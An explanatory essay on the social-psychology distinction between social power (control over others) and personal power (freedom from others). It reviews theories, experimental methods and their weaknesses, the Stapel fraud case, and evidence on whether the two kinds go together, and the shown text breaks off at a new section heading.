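# Social power and personal power: what each does to people, and which of them AI capability resembles

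## What is the difference between power over others and freedom from others?

Social psychologists use the word "power" for two conditions that a person can have separately. Social power is the ability to control or influence what happens to other people. Personal power is freedom from other people's control or influence. For example, a branch manager at an insurance company might have a lot of social power but very little personal power. She decides the pay and shifts of eighty people and whether they keep their jobs, but her own director reads her email, has to approve every purchase above fifty pounds and expects her to answer the phone on Sundays. A furniture maker with no staff and no boss has very little social power but a lot of personal power. He owns his workshop, grows most of his food, could lose any one customer without much effect, and stops work when he likes.

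The distinction matters for the old belief that power corrupts. If people who control others behave differently from people who answer to nobody, the belief might be true of only one group, and a study that combines them will give a muddled answer. The distinction now also matters for artificial intelligence, because AI systems let one person write, program and plan without the assistants and specialists such work used to need. It isn't obvious whether that makes the person more like the manager or the furniture maker.

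Social power is a capacity, so the manager has it even in a year when she dismisses no one. It doesn't have to be harmful. Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, points out that people who care for an infant or a sick relative have a great deal of influence over what happens to them, and that teachers and therapists use their influence to make the other person need them less. In her analysis, these relationships differ from domination in whether the two parties' goals are compatible and whose goals come first. A nurse and a slave owner both have social power, so the question of what social power does to people covers very different relationships.

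Personal power is always freedom from someone in particular. The furniture maker has no boss, but he still answers to the tax office. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, define personal power as the capacity to resist unwanted influence and keep control of one's own outcomes. They distinguish it from autonomy, which in psychology means acting on motives one endorses. In their example, a son has plenty of personal power but little autonomy when he refuses his parents' wish that he become a doctor and then goes into law, which doesn't interest him either.

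### From control over resources to freedom from control

Bertrand Russell's 1938 definition of power, "the production of intended effects", covers both power over others and freedom from others, as well as the skill of a carpenter working alone. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, describes a long tradition of dividing this broad notion into "power over", the control of other people, and "power to", the ability to carry out an action. She uses "personal power" for the ability to act, which is close to freedom from others but differs from it because a person can have one without the other. An imprisoned stonemason still has his skill but is not free, and someone with a private income may be as free as anyone without being able to build a wall.

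From the 1950s, social psychologists concentrated on power over people. In 1959 John French and Bertram Raven listed what can give one person power over another: rewards, punishments, a recognised right to command, expert knowledge, and other people's wish to resemble or please that person. Each works only because somebody else values or fears it. In the same year John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published their theory of interdependence, which treats a relationship as a table of payoffs. Such a table makes it possible to quantify the difference between the manager and the furniture maker.

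*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* gives an example in which two players, A and B, each choose X or Y. B gets 70 points on average when A chooses X and 30 when A chooses Y. The difference, 40 points, is A's "fate control" over B. A averages 40 points from choosing X and 60 from choosing Y, and this difference of 20 is A's "reflexive control", or control over their own score. The game is symmetrical, so B also has a fate control of 40 over A, which means B's choice changes A's score twice as much as A's own choice does. If only B's payoffs changed, so that A's fate control doubled to 80, A's social power would double, but A would be exactly as exposed to B as before. A would gain freedom from B only if A's own payoffs changed to depend less on B's choices.

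Later theorists tended to treat power over others and freedom from others as one thing. The psychologists Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret defined power in 1993 as control over outcomes. Their later theory of "asymmetrical outcome dependency", which *Social power* (Brauer and Bourhis, 2006) lists among the main theories of power, concerns relationships in which one party needs the other more. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, explain that on such a view, a person who controls what others want can influence them, while a person who controls what he himself wants is hard for others to influence. The less dependent party in a lopsided relationship has both advantages. Overbeck observes that psychologists went on to study mostly the extreme case, in which the weaker party depends on the stronger and the stronger depends on nobody, although in many real organisations a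 manager's pay depends on how well her subordinates perform. An experimenter who builds the extreme case gives the participant both social and personal power, and so can't tell which of them produced the result.

Two later papers again separated power over others from freedom from others. Van Dijke and Poppe (2006), in *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics*, disputed the common claim that people want power over others for its own sake, and proposed that much of what looks like a wish to dominate is a wish not to depend on anyone. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, used the same terms, "social power" and "personal power", but applied the distinction to how power changes people rather than to what people want. They argued that each kind should affect behaviour differently, and reported opposite effects on stereotyping.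 Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, could reproduce that result only in part.

### Pratto's proposal: power as reaching one's goals

Most of these theories of power treat it as a property of a relationship, which Pratto thinks is the wrong place to start. She asks whether, on that view, she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec emperor. He had an army, gold and far more means of coercion, but she can fly in aeroplanes, listen to Mozart and, because she is alive, still reach her own goals. A purely relational theory can't answer her question, because she and Montezuma never had a relationship.

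Her other cases bear more directly on the distinction between social and personal power. An infant with devoted parents can't leave them or get food elsewhere, so if power is measured by dependence, the infant has none. Yet everyone in the house puts the infant's goals first, as people do for the stronger party in a relationship of domination. If power comes from having many attractive alternatives, the most powerful person would be someone who needs nobody, but such a person probably has few relationships through which to get anything done. She complains that theorists have been using "power" to mean both something people gain through relationships and freedom from relationships.

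Pratto defines power without mentioning relationships. Empowerment is the state of being able to reach one's goals, and power is whatever makes that state possible. Pratto avoids calling power an ability because an ability belongs to the person, while power in this sense depends on the fit between what a person can do and what the surroundings allow. A skilled stonemason can't build without stones, and if the stones are too heavy to lift, he can get stronger or break them up. Power can also be judged by an absolute standard, which is well-being and, most basically, survival. One can therefore ask whether a destitute family has enough power without comparing it with anyone else.

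Reicher (2016), in *Oh dear, what can the matter be?*, welcomes the debate but rejects both of Pratto's main claims, that power isn't relational and that its ends are ultimately about survival. He adds that Pratto takes the people and groups who have goals as given, when power relations help to form them. Leach and colleagues agree with Pratto that a lack of autonomy is central to being powerless, but they deny that having a lot of power over others amounts to having a lot of autonomy, so they still want a separate word for influence.

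Pratto's definition seems most useful for judging whether a person can get what she is after, whichever kind of power she uses. The manager may get it by giving orders and the furniture maker by using a chisel, and they could be equally powerful by this definition. Finding out whether giving orders does something to a person that chiselling doesn't still requires separating the two kinds of power. Pratto can make this distinction in her own terms, since she describes domination as reaching one's goals by curtailing someone else's, but doing so makes other people part of the account again.

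### Why the two might change people differently

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel based their predictions on a contrast between independence and interdependence. Social power ties its holder to other people. The manager reaches her targets only if her eighty subordinates do their work, so she has a reason to find out which of them are careful and which are careless. If she relies on a stereotype ("he's young, he'll be unreliable"), she may lose a good worker. Personal power separates its holder from other people. Little in the furniture maker's life depends on what his neighbours are really like, so a crude picture of them is enough. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel therefore predicted that personal power would make people stereotype more than social power does. They expected the two kinds to have similar effects where ties to others don't matter, as with behavioural approach, a readiness to pursue rewards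 and act rather than watch for threats and hold back.

There are arguments on both sides about how firmly social power ties a person down. Overbeck describes a view in sociology and political theory that leaders hold power only as long as subordinates consent, and that subordinates consent only as long as the leader does what the role demands. If a boss refuses to decide anything or discipline anyone, people will eventually stop carrying out her orders. This supports the interdependence account. Pratto notes, however, that a boss needs employees but can often replace any particular one, while an employee can't take his request to another boss. The boss may therefore depend heavily on having a staff but hardly at all on any one employee. If so, she has less reason to pay close attention to each of them than the theory assumes.

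One can also argue for the reverse prediction, that social power increases stereotyping. Fiske proposed in 1993 that powerful people stereotype others to keep control and to justify the existing order (Lai, 2023, *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*). People whose position consists in standing above others have such an order to justify, while a hermit does not, so on this argument social power should increase stereotyping. Fiske also held that people who depend on one another pay more attention to facts that don't fit the stereotype, the idea Lammers and colleagues built on. Her work can thus support either prediction, depending on whether one assumes that powerful people need their subordinates or need to keep them subordinate.

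Much may depend on how the holder sees her position. Lai describes a related distinction between people who think of their power as opportunity and feel free and independent, and people who think of it as responsibility and feel bound to look after others. Two managers with the same job could differ in this way. The interdependence account fits a manager who feels responsible for her staff, but it applies much less to one who sees them as tools.

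### What personal power is made of

"Freedom from other people's control" covers at least three things. Independence means not needing other people's resources, labour or consent to reach one's goals. Personal control is the feeling of being able to steer one's own life. Impunity means that other people cannot punish or stop one. This division is only for clarity, and psychologists have no standard scale based on it. The furniture maker has considerable independence and personal control but little or no impunity, because he will end up in court if he cheats a customer. Each of the three can also occur without the other two.

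A subsistence farmer who grows her own food, mends her own roof and needs nobody's permission to plant is independent. But a late frost can ruin her year, so she doesn't feel in control of her life. The district court can also fine her like anyone else.

A hospital surgeon who has arranged her work and family more or less as she wanted, and feels that she decides how her life goes, has personal control. But she couldn't operate without nurses, an anaesthetist and a hospital to pay for them, and the medical regulator can end her career.

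A constitutional monarch whom no court can try has at least legal impunity. But Parliament pays for the household, officials set the schedule, and ministers write the speeches, so the monarch depends on other people for nearly everything and may well feel little control over their own life.

Researchers don't all measure the same part of "personal power". Leach and colleagues used three questions about personal control, meaning how much control and influence people feel they have over their lives and their fate. Someone confined to bed by illness could score low on these even if nobody gives her orders. Lai's questionnaire includes the statement that no one can force the respondent to do anything against their will, which is closer to impunity. Kim and May ask whether people can ignore others when they make decisions. In a sample of 247 people, their measure of personal power had a correlation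 of 0.39 with an established scale for the sense of control over one's life. The two measures therefore share about 15 per cent of their variation, which is too little for one to substitute for the other.

The parts also give a person different reasons to behave well or badly. Someone who needs nobody has less cause to pay attention to others, and someone whom nobody can punish has less cause to restrain himself. Feeling in control of her life gives the surgeon no less cause to do either. We therefore can't infer from a finding about people who feel in control of their lives what happens to people who need nobody or whom nobody can punish.

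### Three misleading terms

The labels are easy to confuse, even for specialists. In the concluding paragraph of their manuscript, Leach and colleagues use "personal power" to mean influence and "social power" to mean autonomy, the reverse of their own definitions.

The "personal sense of power" scale, which Cameron Anderson, Oliver John and Dacher Keltner published in 2012, has the most misleading name. The name suggests personal power, but most of the scale's eight statements concern influence over others, such as whether the respondent can get people to listen or to do what the respondent wants. Lai uses it to measure social power, and so do Leach and colleagues. Kim and May doubt that it measures even social power cleanly, because people may listen politely and then do as they like, and someone may "get to make the decisions" only within limits that others have set. Among 220 people,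 the scale correlated about equally with Kim and May's measures of personal power (0.27) and social power (0.26). The link with social power is probably weak partly because of how Kim and May worded their own measure. It asks people whether they agree with statements like "I dictate what others do", which averaged 2.7 on a seven-point scale, and many people with real influence at work would hesitate to describe it that way. Results from the 2012 scale are best read as results about felt influence over others.

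Writers on management use "personal power" differently, to mean the influence that comes from a leader's own expertise and likeability rather than from the job. *Examining the Relationship Between Leaders' Power Use, Followers' Motivational Outlooks* (Peyton, Zigarmi and Fowler, 2019) reports earlier research in which managers' "personal power (expert and referent)" had the largest effect on how employees experienced their workplace. Expert and referent power both come from French and Raven's list. Expert power rests on followers' belief that the leader knows more than they do, and referent power on their wish to be like the leader or to be associated with him. A much-admired engineer whose colleagues follow her advice has this sort of personal power, but it is power over others, and she can have it whether or not anyone controls her.

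The American psychologist David McClelland, who studied the need for power, distinguished a "personalised" power motive, the wish to dominate or impress others for one's own advantage, from a "socialised" one, the wish to influence them for the good of a group or a cause. Both motives are wishes for influence over other people, and they differ in what the influence is for, so they don't correspond to "personal" and "social" power despite the similar names. A dictator who enjoys being feared and a union organiser who wants better wages for her members both want social power. The furniture maker, who mostly wants to be left alone, fits neither of McClelland's categories.

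## How do researchers study the two kinds of power, and how far can the methods be trusted?

Psychologists have four main ways to study what power does to people. They ask people to remember having power, put them in a role that carries it, give them real control over money, or ask people in ordinary life how much power they have. Studies that compare social with personal power have relied mostly on memories and questionnaires.

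### Writing about a memory

The recall task goes back to Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From power to action*. Researchers ask the high-power group to recall "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals". The instructions, reproduced in Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power*, define this as controlling whether other people get something they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. Participants write down what happened and how it felt. A second group writes about a time when someone else had power over them, and a third about something dull, such as the previous day. All three groups then do another task, and the researchers compare them. In an early experiment, people who had written about having power were more likely to move a fan blowing cold air in their faces.

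Researchers often use the task because it is cheap and works online. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 power experiments in which 54 per cent of the manipulations were "primes". Primes are meant to put people in a powerful or powerless frame of mind, usually without changing how much power they have.

Researchers separate the two kinds of power by changing the writing prompt. Leach and colleagues had one group write about an event in which they had control over others, and a second group about an event in which they had no control over others. A third group wrote about not being controlled by others, a fourth about being controlled, and a fifth about their last trip to buy groceries. Each participant wrote for seven minutes in a private cubicle, then rated on nine-point scales how much control and influence they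 had over what happened to other people, and how much they had over what happened to themselves.

The prompts seem to separate the two kinds of power reasonably well. Leach and colleagues pooled their data with data from earlier studies. People who recalled controlling others reported about one standard deviation more influence, and 0.7 standard deviations less autonomy, than people who recalled being free of control. But these ratings describe the remembered event and don't show that participants still felt powerful or free when they began the next task.

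Participants also choose their own memories. When asked about power over others, one person may write about managing a shop and another about babysitting. The prompt for personal power allows an even wider range. For "not controlled by others", people could write about a week alone in the mountains, which is mostly independence, their first term at university, which is more like personal control, or an evening when their parents were away and wouldn't find out what they did, which is closer to impunity. Averaging the results across such essays can't show which of the three made a difference.

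The older studies are also ambiguous. Galinsky and colleagues defined power as the ability to control resources, one's own and other people's, without social interference. This definition covers both social and personal power, but their prompt asks only about power over others.

### Roles, games and questionnaires

Assigning roles avoids the variation in people's memories, because everyone in the high-power group has the same job. The experimenter makes one participant the manager and another the subordinate, or asks each to imagine being a boss or an employee and write about it. But the job usually brings both social and personal power, and perhaps a sense of status or duty as well. According to Khademi and colleagues, the manager's decisions also typically change nothing for either participant.

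Sturm and Antonakis would prefer that researchers borrow from economics and give participants real power. Their main suggestion is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger, who must accept her decision. The experimenter can vary how many strangers the decision affects, how much money there is, and what each option costs the decider. One option might make the others richer at her expense, and another might do the reverse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues varied the number of followers and the payouts in this way. The instructions never mention power or call anyone a dictator.

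A dictator game mixes power over others with impunity. One player decides how to split money with a stranger, who can't refuse the split or retaliate and usually never learns who made it. If the dictator keeps most of the money, she may do so because controlling someone has changed her or because she is safe from retaliation.

Khademi and colleagues built a game that isolates power over others better. In each group of seven, one person, the allocator, distributed five lottery tickets among five receivers and could keep none. The seventh person only watched. Allocator and observer both got a fixed three dollars, and neither depended on anyone else's choice, so the main difference between them was that the allocator decided something for other people. A matching game for personal power would hold a player's control over others constant and vary how much control others had over the player. *Allure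 of Power* (2025) describes earlier economics experiments that partly address this, in which people wanted the right to decide even when it didn't bring them more money, possibly because they value autonomy. But those experiments measured how much people want to decide, not how deciding affects them.

Questionnaires let researchers study people whose power is real and has lasted for years. The second study in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, a large field study, used people's ratings of their own social and personal power to predict how much they stereotyped. Lai recruited 377 people through Facebook and LinkedIn and asked how much they agreed with statements about their influence over others and their own freedom, such as "I feel free to do what I wish".

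Nobody assigned the power in these studies at random. Sturm and Antonakis note that easily corrupted people may be the ones who seek office, so corruption among officials would show little about what office does to people. Plato had the same worry and wanted to keep such people out of government. The problem also applies to freedom. A man who has never been curious about other people may become a self-employed furniture maker for that reason, and his crude picture of his neighbours would then be older than his independence. Lai adjusted her results for gender, age, education, income and financial status, which helps with some rival explanations but not with this one. When the same person reports both their power and their attitudes, a habit of giving flattering answers can also affect both.

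### Do participants act out what they think is expected?

Sturm and Antonakis's main objection to recall and role-play is that both reveal what the experiment is about. They compare two participants who face a hypothetical choice between a selfish and a generous option. Subject A has just written an essay about having power, and subject B has written about yesterday. A probably realises that the experiment is about power, has some idea of how powerful people behave, and continues the story she began in her essay, while B has no such story to continue. If people in A's position choose selfishly more often than people in B's, the difference may come from power or from their beliefs about powerful people. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants do what the experiment seems to call for.

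Many researchers ask participants after the essay how powerful they feel, to check that the prompt worked. This may make things worse, because the question gives participants another hint about the study's purpose. Some researchers instead have independent readers count references to power in the essays, but this confirms only that participants wrote on the assigned topic.

Khademi and colleagues tested the complaint. In a preliminary study of 606 people, 44 per cent of those who did the recall task mentioned power or control when asked what the study was about, compared with 15 per cent of those who played the lottery-ticket game. Of the 1,632 participants in the main experiment, some did the recall task and others played the ticket game, and half of each group also said how powerful they felt. Everyone then described their willingness to take risks and made two kinds of risky choice with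 real money.

Both the recall task and the question about feeling powerful made participants substantially more likely to guess the hypothesis. Power slightly increased self-reported risk-taking but had no significant effect on either of the choices that involved money. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if participants were saying what they thought powerful people say.

We would also expect this result if a small amount of power doesn't make people gamble. The allocator had real power but very little of it, since each lottery ticket gave its receiver a one-in-ten chance of a dollar and the prizes the allocator controlled were worth fifty cents on average. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust self-reports, but a weaker reason to conclude that power has no effect on behaviour.

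This objection matters more when the hypothesis is easy to guess. "Power corrupts" is a proverb, so participants who have just written about being in charge can easily guess why they are being asked about cheating. Hardly anyone would guess that remembering freedom is supposed to increase stereotyping while remembering authority reduces it. And when both groups write about a kind of power, they get similar hints about the study's purpose. Demand effects are therefore probably a bigger problem for studies of hypocrisy and selfishness than for studies comparing how the two kinds of power affect stereotyping. They could still distort that comparison if participants expect bosses and free spirits to behave differently.

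Experimenters can also give participants hints. Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments by Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey on whether experimenters unintentionally treat participants differently when they know each participant's group and what the study predicts. Leach and colleagues guarded against this by having a computer assign the conditions without revealing them to the experimenter. Online studies also largely avoid the problem because participants never meet an experimenter.

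### Power or powerlessness?

Without a control group with neither high nor low power, researchers can't tell whether power or powerlessness caused a difference between groups. Suppose 30 per cent of a high-power group cheat on a test and 20 per cent of a low-power group do. If 20 per cent of people would have cheated anyway, power increased cheating. If 30 per cent would have, powerlessness reduced cheating and power had no effect.

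Most power experiments have no control group. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles. In 257 of them (64.4 per cent), researchers compared high power only with low power. Another 74 had a control group but only one power condition, which was high power in 71 of them. Only 68 studies (17 per cent) had all three groups. Even so, in the high-versus-low studies whose discussions could be coded, researchers attributed the effect to high power in 52.5 per cent and to low power in 6.2 per cent.

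Researchers also cannot assume that powerless people behave in the opposite way to powerful people. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship makes people on both sides think about what they can get out of it. In their two experiments, people low in power took less action than people high in power, but both groups treated others as tools to the same extent. A study that compared only these two groups would have found no effect of power on objectification, even if both groups differed from people dealing with an equal.

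*Differentiating Social and Personal Power* avoids this problem because it compared social and personal power with a control condition and had no low-power groups. When Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment, social and personal power differed from each other on stereotyping, but neither differed significantly from the control. Their result therefore doesn't show whether authority made people more careful or freedom made them less so.

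It is hard to find a neutral condition. In a pre-test by Khademi and colleagues, people who wrote about buying groceries rated how powerful they felt at 3.94 out of 7. Observers in the ticket game were also meant to be neutral, but they averaged 2.71, slightly below the 2.88 of the receivers who depended on the allocator. Watching someone else hand out the tickets seems to have felt much like being powerless. Khademi and colleagues used the observers as their comparison group because they wanted the two methods to produce similar differences in felt power. But part of the gap between allocators and observers may be due to how powerless the observers felt.

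Remembering a grocery trip is not perfectly neutral for personal power either. In Leach and colleagues' data, people who remembered shopping reported about as much autonomy as people who remembered having power over others. Most adults choose their own groceries, so a memory meant to be neutral involves some freedom.

### When the memory doesn't come easily

Some researchers have failed to reproduce the effects of primes. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation under which the recall task would still be valid. People judge themselves partly by how easily examples come to mind. In a well-known study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, participants who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to list six, because twelve were hard to find. People who struggle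 to remember ever having had power may likewise conclude that they have little.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues tested this in four online experiments. In the first three, participants recalled having or lacking power, completed the outcome measure, and then rated how easy it had been to remember. The first experiment measured the confidence of 97 people on a seven-point scale. Among people who found remembering easy (one standard deviation above the average), those who recalled having power were 1.17 points more confident than those who recalled lacking it. There was no difference among people who found it hard.

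The other two outcomes are closer to corruption. In the second experiment, 146 people imagined that their landlord had asked them to leave as soon as possible, and said how quickly they would go. In the third, 100 people said how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Power had no significant effect on average in either experiment. It increased disobedience and tolerance of speeding only among those who remembered easily. Among those who found it hard, the difference tended to go the other way, but not significantly.

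The fourth experiment varied the difficulty by asking people to recall either two or eight episodes, and ease again changed how much power affected confidence. This answers the objection to the earlier experiments that people who easily remember having power may have a lot of it in real life.

Yet the speeding result may have more to do with powerlessness than with power. If the coefficients follow the coding of the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in ease of recall raised the acceptability of speeding by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale among people who recalled having power, and lowered it by 0.9 points among people who recalled lacking power. Nearly all of the pattern would then come from people who easily recalled lacking power and judged speeding less acceptable. This is the low-power problem again, and it makes the experiment weak evidence that power corrupts.

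The ease explanation could also make the original claim impossible to disprove, because any failed replication could be attributed to participants who found remembering difficult. Researchers can avoid this by measuring ease in every study and predicting beforehand where the effect should appear. In studies of personal power, they would need to measure ease and make predictions separately for each prompt, since a nineteen-year-old student may find it much easier to remember being free than being in charge.

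Small groups are a more ordinary reason for results that don't hold up. Lai notes that the 2009 experiment divided 113 students into six groups, about 19 in each. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least around 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of writing. Small studies that do find a difference tend to overestimate it.

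### Diederik Stapel and the two founding papers

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for many of his publications, co-authored *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* and *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, the 2010 paper that started research on power and moral hypocrisy. Joris Lammers was the first author of both.

Three committees investigated Stapel's work and published a joint final report in November 2012. They found definite fraud in 55 publications from his years in Groningen and Tilburg, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). Willem Levelt, who chaired one of the committees, wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* (Levelt, 2013) that they had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications and found serious evidence of fraud in ten more. He added that ten dissertations completed under Stapel were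 at least partly fraudulent.

These totals don't show whether any particular paper is sound. Lammers wrote his dissertation under Stapel's supervision. According to a *Nature* report reprinted by The Thinker News (2011), he told the journal that he had worked independently of Stapel and collected all his PhD data himself, and the committee's interim report noted that the dissertation was not under suspicion. This applies to the two papers only as far as their data came from his PhD.

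Lammers also published a list of the joint articles he was sure about, and said he was unsure of one more. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared his list with Stapel's publications and found one article missing, a different paper on power and behavioural approach that the two men had written with Janka Stoker. This implies that Lammers regarded the stereotyping and hypocrisy papers as sound, though a co-author's assurance doesn't amount to a committee's verdict.

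The publisher's abstract pages for the stereotyping and hypocrisy papers do not mark either one as retracted. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding that the data are genuine. Data collected by other people are a better reason to believe a result, and Mayiwar and Lai's partial replication provides some for the stereotyping experiment. Leach and colleagues also reused the 2009 data, which account for 112 of the roughly 796 participants whose essays they pooled.

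### From a remembered episode to a lasting capability

Writing for seven minutes about a summer job as a shift leader doesn't give someone any more power than she had before. If the essay affects her, it does so through how she feels or what she has been thinking about. Real power also changes what people can do. The furniture maker can turn away a customer he dislikes, even if he hasn't thought about his freedom for years. A recall study can't detect that kind of effect because it gives people no new options.

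Feelings are also a poor guide to how much power a person has. In Khademi and colleagues' first pre-test, people who recalled having power over someone rated their feeling of power at 5.16 out of 7 on average, and people who handed out fifty cents' worth of lottery tickets rated theirs at 5.38. Those ratings leave little room on the scale for someone with far more power, such as an employer of eighty people, to score higher. People can also feel more powerful without behaving differently. When researchers repeated the studies of "power posing", in which people adopt an expansive posture, participants reported feeling more powerful but didn't take more risks.

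It is hard to predict whether lasting power has larger or smaller effects than a remembered episode. The effects might build up in someone who has been a manager for ten years, because she has had time to form habits and her staff have had time to learn what she doesn't want to hear. But she has also had to deal with complaints, audits and the same people every day, which might restrain her in ways that don't apply to a participant who writes a short essay about having power. With personal power, someone who has long been able to do without others may gradually lose touch with them, or may stop noticing his independence and behave like everybody else.

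Sturm and Antonakis think researchers needn't choose between artificial experiments and field studies that can't show causes, because a game with real stakes gives participants real power and lets researchers assign it at random. But they accept that such games are limited by the researcher's budget and by how closely the decisions resemble those made outside the laboratory. The games are also short, ending within the hour. Impunity is the hardest part of personal power to reproduce. An experimenter can promise anonymity and prevent the other player from retaliating, but participants still know that they are in a study and that someone will look at the results.

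## Does one kind of power bring the other, and which do people want?

Leach and colleagues predicted that people with a lot of social power would also have a lot of personal power, but this prediction failed. Earlier writers on power had mostly taken it for granted, and most people would expect someone who gains power over others to become freer. A newly promoted supervisor, for example, has one fewer boss above her and can give the dull jobs to somebody else. Leach and colleagues didn't predict the reverse, that freedom would bring influence. They expected people who lack freedom to lack influence as well, but thought people who lack influence might still be free.

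### Power and freedom in remembered episodes

Leach and colleagues ran a new experiment on 298 students at a European university, most of them women of about nineteen, and combined the results with data from 498 people in earlier experiments. Those data came from the 2009 stereotyping paper and from two experiments that Lammers, Stoker, Rink and Galinsky published in 2016, one with 205 participants in the United States and one with 181 in India. All participants described an episode from memory, then rated their influence and autonomy in it.

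The table gives the main differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that the group in the first column gave the higher rating.

| Participants remembered | Compared with | Rating | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power over others | no power over others | influence | 1.62 | 0.37 to 2.87 |
| freedom from control | someone controlling them | autonomy | 2.10 | 0.84 to 3.37 |
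| power over others | no power over others | autonomy | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.77 |
| power over others | a neutral event | autonomy | −0.09 | −0.69 to 0.51 |
| power over others | someone controlling them | autonomy | 1.41 | 0.78 to 2.04 |
| no power over others | someone controlling them | autonomy | 1.13 | 0.32 to 1.94 |
| freedom from control | a neutral event | influence | 0.29 | −0.72 to 1.31 |
| freedom from control | someone controlling them | influence | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.66 |
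| someone controlling them | a neutral event | influence | −0.60 | −0.97 to −0.23 |

(The paper prints 0.44 as the lower limit in the second-last row, which must be a slip. The test statistic implies 0.22.)

The first two rows only confirm that participants wrote about the right kind of episode. In the next two, surprisingly, people who remembered having power over others reported about as much autonomy as people who remembered having none or who remembered a neutral event. The intervals, however, are wide enough to fit a true difference of half a standard deviation in favour of the powerful, or a somewhat larger one against them. So Leach and colleagues did not find that power over others brings freedom, but their data don't rule it out.

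People with power over others did feel much more autonomous than people under someone else's control, by 1.41 standard deviations. Leach and colleagues suggest that gaining influence may therefore help people recover lost freedom, though not rise above the ordinary level. But people who remembered having no influence also felt far more autonomous than those under someone's control, by 1.13 standard deviations. Having power over others seems to have added very little to participants' sense of freedom beyond what they gained from not being controlled.

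In the other direction, people who remembered being free reported somewhat more influence than people who remembered being controlled by someone else. Most of that gap probably comes from the controlled group, because they reported less influence than people who remembered a neutral event, while the difference between the free and neutral groups could easily be due to chance. The controlled group reported about as little influence as people asked to remember having none. This makes sense if people need some say over their own affairs before they can have any over other people's. For example, an employee who can't leave her desk without permission would find it hard to organise her colleagues.

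One result fits this account badly. In the new experiment, people who remembered having no influence over others reported 0.43 standard deviations less autonomy than people who remembered shopping for groceries. If lacking influence does not reduce freedom, the two groups should have reported about the same autonomy. Leach and colleagues treat the finding as tentative because it comes from a single sample, but the neutral events in some of their other comparisons also come from few samples.

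The University of Kent, where two of the researchers worked, said in a press release that moving up "the greasy pole in the office" doesn't make people feel freer. That claim goes further than the research, which didn't follow anyone through a promotion. The results also varied a good deal between samples, possibly because power over others carries heavier obligations in some countries than in others.

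### The survey of 266 students

Leach and colleagues then asked whether the same pattern appears in people's general view of their lives. They gave questionnaires to 287 first- and second-year undergraduates and dropped 21 who failed attention checks. The "personal sense of power" scale measured influence over others, and three questions measured control over one's own life. The two measures correlated at 0.21, so they shared only about 4 per cent of their variation.

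The researchers used quantile regression because a single correlation can hide a link that is strong in one part of the range and absent in another. Ordinary regression estimates how average influence changes as people feel more in control of their lives. Quantile regression estimates how other points in the range of influence change, such as the 10th percentile, below which a tenth of people fall. The 10th and 20th percentiles of influence were clearly higher among people who felt more in control. The researchers found a shallow link at the 80th percentile and no significant link at the median or the 90th. When they instead estimated personal control from influence, the link was significant at the 10th and 80th percentiles of personal control.

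This is roughly what we would expect from the recall data. People with very little of one kind of power tend to have little of the other, but further up, a person's influence predicts her freedom less well. The link at the bottom could also arise because students who are depressed or worn out probably give gloomy answers to both questionnaires. And the most powerful tenth of a class of twenty-year-olds includes few people with much power by any ordinary standard, so the survey can't show what happens to employers or ministers.

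Kim and May have since measured the link in a much larger group, using their own scale. Across 2,430 people, the correlation between social and personal power was 0.17, though it ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 in individual samples. They also asked 247 people to do two recall tasks, one about social power and one about personal power. Remembering high rather than low personal power raised people's personal power scores and left their social power scores about the same, while the social task mainly raised social power scores. So the two kinds of power seem weakly related in people's lives, and a researcher can change how people feel about one without much affecting the other.

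### Why authority may not feel like freedom

Leach and colleagues attribute the lack of a link between social and personal power to responsibility and scrutiny. In modern theories of leadership, managers should attend to their subordinates' ideas and priorities, and many companies now collect ratings of a manager from her subordinates and peers as well as her boss. More authority therefore brings her more duties and more people watching how she carries them out, which may offset the discretion she gains.

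The explanation is plausible, but neither of their studies measured responsibility or scrutiny. Scrutiny is an unlikely explanation for the new experiment, since few nineteen-year-olds have probably had their performance as a boss appraised. Responsibility fits them better. A babysitter, for example, decides when the children go to bed, but because she is responsible for them she can't go home until their parents come back.

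Leach and colleagues suggest that people expect authority to bring more freedom than it does because tyrants and overpaid bankers come to mind more easily than conscientious middle managers. People who lack power may then picture a position with all of the opportunities and none of the duties. They add that the duties may depend on how a leader holds her position. In one evolutionary account, followers give a leader prestige in return for her services, which ties her to their needs. A leader who rules by force has no such obligation and may therefore be freer.

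They also think that the two kinds of power may go together again at the very top. The last of the 2016 studies found some sign that rank brings autonomy at the highest levels of an organisation, where nobody above the holder can evaluate or control her. Leach and colleagues add that this holds only inside the same organisation. A board can still dismiss a hired chief executive. A founder who owns most of the voting shares comes closer to having nobody above him, and a dictator with a loyal army closer still. Hardly any such people take part in psychology experiments, so the suggestion remains mostly untested. If it is right, a person who wants only to be free could have a reason to keep rising, because the middle ranks would give her more duties and little more freedom.

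### Which kind people prefer

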